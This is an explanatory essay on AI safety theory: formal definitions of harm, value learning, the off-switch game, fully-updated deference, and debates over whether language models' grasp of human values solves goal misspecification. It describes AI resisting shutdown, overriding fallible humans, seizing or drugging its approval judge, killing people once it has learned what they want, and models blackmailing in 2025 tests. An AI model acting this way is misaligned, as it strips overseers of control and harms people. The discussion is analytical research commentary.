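Since 2022, several researchers have tried to define harm mathematically. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) builds on the most widely accepted philosophical account, in which an action harms a person if she would have been better off without it. Its main example is a choice between two drugs. Of 100 patients, 50 would recover untreated. Drug A saves 30 of the other 50 and has no effect on anyone else. Drug B saves 40 of them but kills 10 patients who would have recovered. Both drugs leave 80 people well, so a machine that only counts recoveries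 would rate them equally, but doctors prefer drug A.

To capture the difference, Richens and colleagues compare each patient's outcome under the chosen action $a$ with the outcome the same patient would have had under a default action $\bar a$, here no treatment. Leaving out the patient's circumstances, the expected harm is

$$h(a) = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\; U_{\bar a} - U_a)\big]$$

where $U$ measures how well off the patient is. Because the maximum is inside the average, one patient's gain can't cancel another's loss. If recovery is worth 1 and death 0, drug A's harm is 0 and drug B's is 0.1. The machine then maximises expected utility minus $\lambda h$, which is the earlier penalty for harm with a definition of harm filled in. Any positive $\lambda$ makes it choose drug A.

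The weight $\lambda$ still matters. If drug B is the only drug available, it scores $0.8 - 0.1\lambda$, against 0.5 for no treatment. With $\lambda$ above 3, the machine treats nobody, and 30 more people in every hundred die than if everyone took the drug. In less drastic cases, giving up some benefit to reduce harm can be worthwhile. Richens and colleagues estimated that a dose of the antipsychotic aripiprazole slightly below the most effective one would reduce harm by 90% and the benefit by only 2%.

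They also prove that scoring outcomes alone isn't enough to prevent needless harm. Under mild assumptions, for any objective that depends only on the situation, the action and what actually happened, there is some change in the environment after which maximising that objective causes needless harm. This is true even if people set the scores to discourage harm. The result supports the suspicion in the FAQ that no fixed list of scores will be enough, although it doesn't show that such changes are common.

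A machine that uses their definition needs a causal model, because nobody can observe what would have happened to the same patient without the drug. If 50 of every 100 patients recover without the drug and 80 of every 100 recover with it, the drug could be harming anywhere from 0 to 20 of every 100.

Even the verdict that only drug B harms anyone depends on how harm is defined. In *Quantifying Harm* (2022), Beckers, Chockler and Halpern calculate that drug A harms 16 patients in a hundred and drug B harms 20. They compare each drug with every available alternative, including the other drug, and take being cured as the standard. Twenty patients die on drug A, and drug B would have cured 16 of them if the two drugs work independently. Drug B kills 20 patients, and they count all of them as harmed, including the 10 whom the disease would have killed anyway.

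They also think that withholding treatment is a bad default, because a doctor who treats nobody would then count as harming nobody. This objection is weaker for question 4.4 than for medicine. A machine whose only goal is to avoid harm could take its default action forever, and people would be safe from it if that action is safe. It would also be useless, so in practice its makers would add another goal and have to choose a $\lambda$.

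*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022), by the same researchers, uses a default level of wellbeing instead of a default action. An event harms somebody if it causes an outcome that is below this level and worse than an alternative would have caused. A customer who leaves no tip therefore harms a waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in a European country where nobody expects one. The researchers give no general method for setting the default, and regard this flexibility as an advantage. It helps people analysing a dispute to see exactly where they disagree, but it is less helpful to a programmer who has to choose a specific value.

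Narrow systems often have an obvious baseline, but a superintelligence does not. For the narrow systems in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024), the baseline is the prediction an expert would have made without the system's help. If a superintelligence's baseline is the world as it was when the machine was first switched on, the machine has a reason to stop people from changing anything, a defect that *Low impact agency* (2023) calls the interference problem. If the baseline is a world in which the machine never existed, it could cure a dying patient and kill her ten years later without this counting as harm, since she would have been dead by then.

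A baseline that moves along with events also causes problems. In *Counterfactual Harm*, Sawant and Stensrud (2025) describe three hypothetical options for tuberculosis: no treatment, strong antibiotics and weak antibiotics. At least half of patients do better on the strong drug than on nothing, and at least half do better on the weak drug than on the strong one. Yet at least two thirds do worse on the weak drug than on nothing. A doctor who switches whenever a new treatment helps at least as many people as it harms, compared with the current one, would move from no treatment to the strong drug and then to the weak one, leaving most patients worse off than with no treatment.

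The circle arises because each new treatment becomes the standard of comparison for the next, and because the rule counts people but ignores how much each one gains or loses. Sawant and Stensrud recommend going back to expected utility, which can't produce circles, but expected utility also failed to separate drug A from drug B. The more recent *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps the counterfactual approach and uses it to measure how many individuals an action harms when it is better on average.

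All of these definitions also need $U$, a measure of how well off a person is. If $U$ counts only pain, then a person whom the machine has rewired to feel none is better off than under any default, and the formula counts the rewiring as a benefit. The formal definitions therefore don't rule out the FAQ's first example. They do add a way to tell causing a loss from failing to prevent one, which rules out some of the worst plans once $U$ is roughly right. A plan to end suffering by killing everyone, for example, would incur an enormous penalty if $U$ gives proper weight to staying alive. Richens and colleagues take $U$ to be the preferences of the person affected, and assume that these are already known.

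## Letting the machine learn what people mean by harm

If nobody can write down a definition of harm, a machine might learn one from examples. Muehlhauser discusses this approach in question 4.6 of MIRI's FAQ. Human judges would rate thousands of actions, laws and character traits for how acceptable they are. The machine would look for the principles behind the ratings and apply them to new cases. Engineers had already taught a program to detect underwater mines by giving it hundreds of examples.

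Muehlhauser first worries that people disagree deeply about morality. This disagreement matters less for question 4.4 than for a complete moral code, since people who disagree about much else still agree that a machine shouldn't kill everybody.

The judges also can rate cases only from the present world, which a superintelligence might change radically. Elsewhere in the FAQ, Muehlhauser describes emulated brains that people could back up and copy by the million. A machine couldn't learn from ratings of ordinary killings whether deleting one of a thousand identical copies counts as a death.

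### The tank story

The examples may also contain coincidences. Muehlhauser tells of researchers who took 100 photographs of camouflaged tanks and 100 of trees, and trained a machine on half of each. It sorted the other half perfectly but did badly on later photographs. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the trees on sunny ones, so the machine had learned to recognise the weather. Testing it on the other half didn't expose the mistake, because those photographs contained the same coincidence.

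The tank story probably doesn't describe a real experiment. Muehlhauser calls it a parable and gives no names, place or date. The writer Gwern titled a 2011 essay "The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend".

If two rules agree on every example that human judges have rated, a machine can't learn from those examples which rule the judges had in mind. Suppose somebody complained in nearly every case the judges rated harmful. A machine that had learned to avoid complaints would pass the tests, and would then have a reason to silence people. Muehlhauser concludes that a trustworthy design needs a detailed model of how people arrive at moral judgements, and that surface similarities between cases aren't enough.

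### Would a clever machine know what we meant?

Some critics think a superintelligence couldn't make mistakes like these, because a machine clever enough to be dangerous would be clever enough to know what people mean. Loosemore makes this argument against the FAQ in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014). He quotes the FAQ's passage about people sitting happily in jars, and finds it inconsistent that a machine could be too intelligent for anyone to stop and yet think benevolence means forcing people into something they violently oppose.

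Loosemore thinks the FAQ assumes one particular design, a logical machine with explicit goal statements that never doubts its conclusions. He reads Muehlhauser and Helm's "literalness" as a statement of this assumption. But he argues that a superintelligence would know that its concepts are vague, that its probabilities contain errors and that it has to cut its searches short. If its programmers told it that the plan with the jars came from a design error, it ought to take them seriously. Loosemore predicts that such a machine would notice the contradiction and redesign itself so that many weak constraints together shaped each decision. He counts people as about seven billion existing minds of that kind.

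Rob Bensinger of MIRI answered an earlier version of this argument in "The genie knows, but doesn't care" (2013). He agrees that a superintelligence would know what its makers meant, but argues that this knowledge wouldn't change its goal. The programmers have to write the goal into the seed AI before anyone, including the seed, fully understands human values, so they can't ask the finished superintelligence how to write it. They could tell the seed to adopt good values once it is clever enough to understand them, but that instruction would have to be coded too, and the seed would act on whatever the code actually specified.

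Bensinger is right about a machine with a written goal. If the goal is to maximise smiles, a machine that doubts its own reasoning has a reason to check whether the jars produce the most smiles. The programmers' protest is evidence that they hate the plan, which the machine may have predicted, but it isn't evidence about the number of smiles.

Loosemore has a better point about checking. Yudkowsky had called it an extremely good idea to include code that compares the machine's goal with what the programmers intended. He then warned that a machine told to maximise the programmers' satisfaction might rewire their brains. Loosemore asks why a machine that has to check with its programmers before acting would rewire their brains before checking. It wouldn't if it had to check before every action, but it might if it were designed to maximise their approval. The danger therefore depends on the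 design. Loosemore's preferred design is more like a neural network, and so more like today's language models, than like a written utility function.

### What would the admirable dead have said?

*Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (Davis 2014), a critical review of Bostrom's book, makes a more concrete proposal. The designers choose a group of admirable people who are dead and whose biographies the machine has read. They instruct it: "Don't do anything that these people would have mostly seriously disapproved of." The people have to be dead because a machine could manipulate the preferences of the living.

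The word "seriously" means that minor objections don't rule out an action, and "mostly" presumably means that one person with eccentric views can't rule out every action. Davis offers the rule as a minimum standard that would stop a machine from exterminating or enslaving us, not as a guide to everyday decisions or a contribution to moral philosophy. He would feel safer with a superintelligence guided by the morality of 2014, or even of 1700, than with one that worked out morality for itself.

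The FAQ raises the opposite worry, that a machine programmed with the most progressive values of ancient Greece would have led the world to a horrifying fate. This objection is weaker against Davis's rule, which only forbids things and so can't make the machine impose Greek customs on anyone. But a group of ancient Greeks might not have seriously disapproved of slavery, so the rule depends heavily on who is in the group. The machine must also predict what the group's members would have thought of plans that nobody in their lifetimes had imagined, and their opinion could depend on how someone explained the plan to them.

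Davis accepts that the rule is useless until machines understand people very well. He expects that they will, because a machine needs to understand people's morals to manipulate people. He can't see what technical difficulty would then remain in making it follow those morals. Bensinger thinks most of the difficulty lies in this last step.

### A machine that isn't sure what we want

Value learning means having a machine infer from evidence what people want, instead of giving it a written definition. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, proposes a version called an assistance game. The machine's only aim is to satisfy human preferences, but it starts out unsure what they are and learns about them from what people do.

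*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), an essay on the dispute between MIRI and Russell's research centre, uses the example of a babysitting robot that takes the children to the park every Saturday. One week the park is on fire, and their mother bars the door and screams at the robot to stop. A robot with a fixed instruction keeps trying to leave, but one that is trying to satisfy the mother takes her behaviour as evidence that she doesn't want the children to go.

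Russell and his colleagues applied the same idea to switching a machine off. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, give a robot three options. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a human decide whether to stop it. Suppose the robot thinks an action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Switching itself off is worth 0. Acting at once is worth

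$$0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times (-10) = 2$$

If the human knows which case is real, she allows the good action and vetoes the bad one, so proposing it is worth

$$0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times 0 = 6$$

The robot does better by leaving the switch alone, even though it thinks the action is probably good. In general, if $U$ is the action's value to the human and she always decides correctly, the robot's gain from deferring is

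$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\max(U, 0)] - \max(\mathbb{E}[U], 0)$$

This is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

Her decision has to depend on how good the action is. If she would allow it 60% of the time whatever its value, deferring is worth only 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, and the robot should act at once. The robot must also allow for her mistakes. Suppose she decides wrongly with probability $e$, and the robot thinks the action is good with probability $p$, which is above one half. Deferring is then worth $10(p - e)$ and acting is worth $10(2p - 1)$, so the robot defers only if

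$$e < 1 - p$$

In other words, the machine defers only if she is less likely to be wrong than it is. At $p = 0.6$ it defers even if she errs almost 40% of the time, but at $p = 0.99$ it overrides her if she errs more than 1% of the time.

Sometimes a machine shouldn't let a person switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) also points out that a robot too uncertain about what people want will keep asking for permission, which makes it too inefficient to be useful. But a superintelligence might judge all of us to be as unfit to switch it off as the toddler is to switch off the car.

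### When the machine has finished learning

Yudkowsky objects that a machine that defers to people only because they have information it wants could instead keep control, learn everything it can about their preferences, and then act. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* describes a machine that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. The humans point out that it still needs them because it doesn't know the colour. It asks, they answer "red", and it kills them and makes red paperclips.

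The example is deliberately absurd, but the same reasoning applies to a machine whose final goal is only slightly wrong. A slight error is likely, because people don't have tidy utility functions for a machine to discover. For example, the essay's author had spent the day writing and rewriting it, sometimes cursing the keyboard. Somebody has to write a rule for inferring preferences from behaviour that correctly determines whether the author likes doing that.

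Russell replied that finding such a rule would still be progress. Nobody can guess the square root of a trillion-digit number, but a programmer can write an algorithm that finds it and prove that the algorithm is correct. Yudkowsky agreed that a rule for learning preferences is almost certainly much simpler than the preferences themselves. But he answered that if the rule is wrong, the machine will pursue the wrong result and won't let anyone shut it down. Russell maintained that the machine would accept shutdown, because it starts with very weak assumptions about what people want and converges on the answer gradually.

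Who is right depends largely on the hypotheses the machine starts with. If these include what people really want and the machine interprets the evidence correctly, it should become confident only as it becomes right. Even then, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note, a human may know something the machine doesn't that would make its plan a disaster. If the hypotheses leave out what people really want, or the machine misreads what people do, it can become confident in a mistake. People would then need the off switch, but the off-switch result would give them no protection.

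Another difficulty is that nobody knows how to build this kind of uncertainty into a neural network by the usual training methods. Russell answers that future systems may combine neural networks with parts that people can program directly.

### What GPT-4 changed

OpenAI released the language model GPT-4 in 2023. It gave mostly sensible answers to moral questions and usually did what people meant. Some people concluded that MIRI had been wrong to think machines wouldn't understand human values. MIRI's researchers replied that they had always expected a superintelligence to understand those values.

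Matthew Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, accepts this reply. An AI that understands human values might lie about them or stay silent, so writing a safe goal requires a function that rates how good an outcome is in a form people can read and use. But Barnett argues that GPT-4 came close to being such a function, with judgement approaching that of an average person, though only in text. MIRI had called this function hard to obtain, separately from the problem of making an AI care about the result, and Barnett doesn't claim that GPT-4 cares.

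The historical evidence is fairly good. In a 2017 talk, MIRI's Nate Soares used an example from the Disney film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse tells a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Soares called this a fairly realistic depiction of AI and said the first difficulty was that the broom's objective left out everything else Mickey cared about. Barnett also quotes Bensinger admitting that he and Yudkowsky hadn't predicted that AI would reach the language ability of GPT-3 or GPT-4 so early, before it could match people in general science. In 2010, Yudkowsky replied "Well said" to a remark that controlling Earth's destiny is only modestly harder than understanding an English sentence.

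In May 2024, Yudkowsky added a note to the top of *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, the post about the Outcome Pump. He wrote that people were misrepresenting the post as proof that he or MIRI had expected superintelligences to have trouble understanding or predicting human values, when it was about the complexity of what someone has to get the machine to want. Barnett replied in the comments that if a program can already judge outcomes, the designers only have to make the machine care about that program's output, which is a much simpler target than all of human values.

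Yudkowsky disagreed. He wrote that a perfect judge might simplify some approaches, but nobody knows how to point an AI at anything, and the judge has to physically exist somewhere. If the judge is a person pressing a button, the machine will learn that it can drug the person or seize the button. Another commenter compared this to having a reliable score for the genes a cell should have but no way to put them there. Barnett answered that evaluating a plan is usually easier than producing one, and that other AI tools could help people keep control of the judging.

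Barnett's historical argument is the stronger one. MIRI did present writing a good objective as a serious difficulty in its own right, and language models have reduced that difficulty. But to resolve question 4.4, the judge would have to stay reliable while a superintelligence searched for plans that the judge rates highly. Sensible answers to ordinary questions are weak evidence that it would, since a good planner will find whatever mistakes the judge makes.

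A year after his 2023 post, Barnett restated his point by recalling that, around 2015, many people who worried about AI expected a general AI to follow its stated goal rigidly, to a catastrophic extreme. Language models instead usually act on what the user means. This is good evidence against the FAQ's claim that *any* superintelligence would interpret its goals literally, at least as a claim about common sense.

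Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope went further in "AI is easy to control" (2023). They argued that models learn human values early in training, before they could be dangerous, because the training text is full of them. They also argued that developers can inspect and change everything inside a network. Their essay is now mainly useful as a record of how optimistic some researchers were about that year's models.

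### Do safe motives have to be human?

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training gives a machine strange motives that only resemble ours, and they expect such motives to lead to catastrophe in more powerful machines. In a later essay than the one on fragile values, Carlsmith thinks the motives may well be strange but doubts that catastrophe follows.

Carlsmith accepts for the sake of argument that a slightly wrong long-term goal, pursued with extreme force, would produce a nearly worthless world. But he argues that, rather than a machine with such a goal, people need one that follows instructions and rejects actions such as resisting shutdown or taking over in the dangerous situations it actually meets. It needn't reject them for human reasons. He compares it to image classifiers, which can be reliable enough to use even though they make mistakes on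 specially altered pictures that wouldn't fool a person.

Carlsmith also points out that language models acquire concepts such as honesty and harmlessness early in their development. Humans had no concept of genetic fitness as they evolved, so natural selection could not make them care about it. This weakens Bensinger's argument, in which the programmers must write the seed's goal before the seed can understand them. Developers can train a language model's behaviour after it has learned the relevant concepts. A model can still have a concept without being motivated by it, but Carlsmith thinks that having it early makes the motivation more likely.

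Carlsmith, who was about to join Anthropic when he wrote this, concedes that a machine with any long-term goal could look for a plan that gets around the actions it dislikes. This is the same as the FAQ's argument about obstacles. He also concedes that alien motives are harder to predict in new situations, and he thinks relying on them in machines smarter than people would be extremely dangerous.

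### What companies now ask of their models

AI companies now rely heavily on their models' understanding. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude mostly explains how the company hopes the model will weigh considerations, and includes only a few fixed prohibitions. These limit what Claude may do but don't require it to prevent others from doing the same things, so it can always satisfy them by refusing. Asimov's First Law also forbids harm through inaction, so a robot can't always satisfy it by refusing.

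OpenAI made a similar choice in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026). It wants its models to serve what people value, within firm boundaries set by the company, and it treats instructions as ordinarily the clearest signal of what people value. It wants more capable models to use judgement where the instructions don't cover a situation. Both companies want nearly the opposite of the machine in the FAQ, although the documents are evidence only of what the companies want, not of what the models do.

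A model that understands people's values could still do harm by misjudging its situation. Suppose testers tell a model it is in a simulation and ask it to break into a computer system, but a configuration mistake has connected the model to the internet. The model sees some evidence that the system is real but discounts it and carries on.

The literalness described in the FAQ wouldn't explain this hypothetical case well, because the model would be wrong about where it was, not about what "harm" means. Bensinger's genie wouldn't be a perfect fit either, because the model might believe it was in a simulation. Its mistake would be to give its doubts too little weight. Anthropic's 2025 blackmail tests, in which models wrote that an action was unethical and then took it, are closer to the genie.

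Even a small doubt should be enough to stop it. Suppose finishing the task is worth 1 and breaking into a real system is worth −100. A 5% chance that the system is real then makes carrying on worth 0.95 − 5, or about −4. Stopping to ask would be much better, and a machine that reasoned as in the off-switch game would do so if it could. A judge of the kind Barnett describes would very probably reject a plan to break into a stranger's computers, but only if somebody also gave it the evidence that the computers were real.
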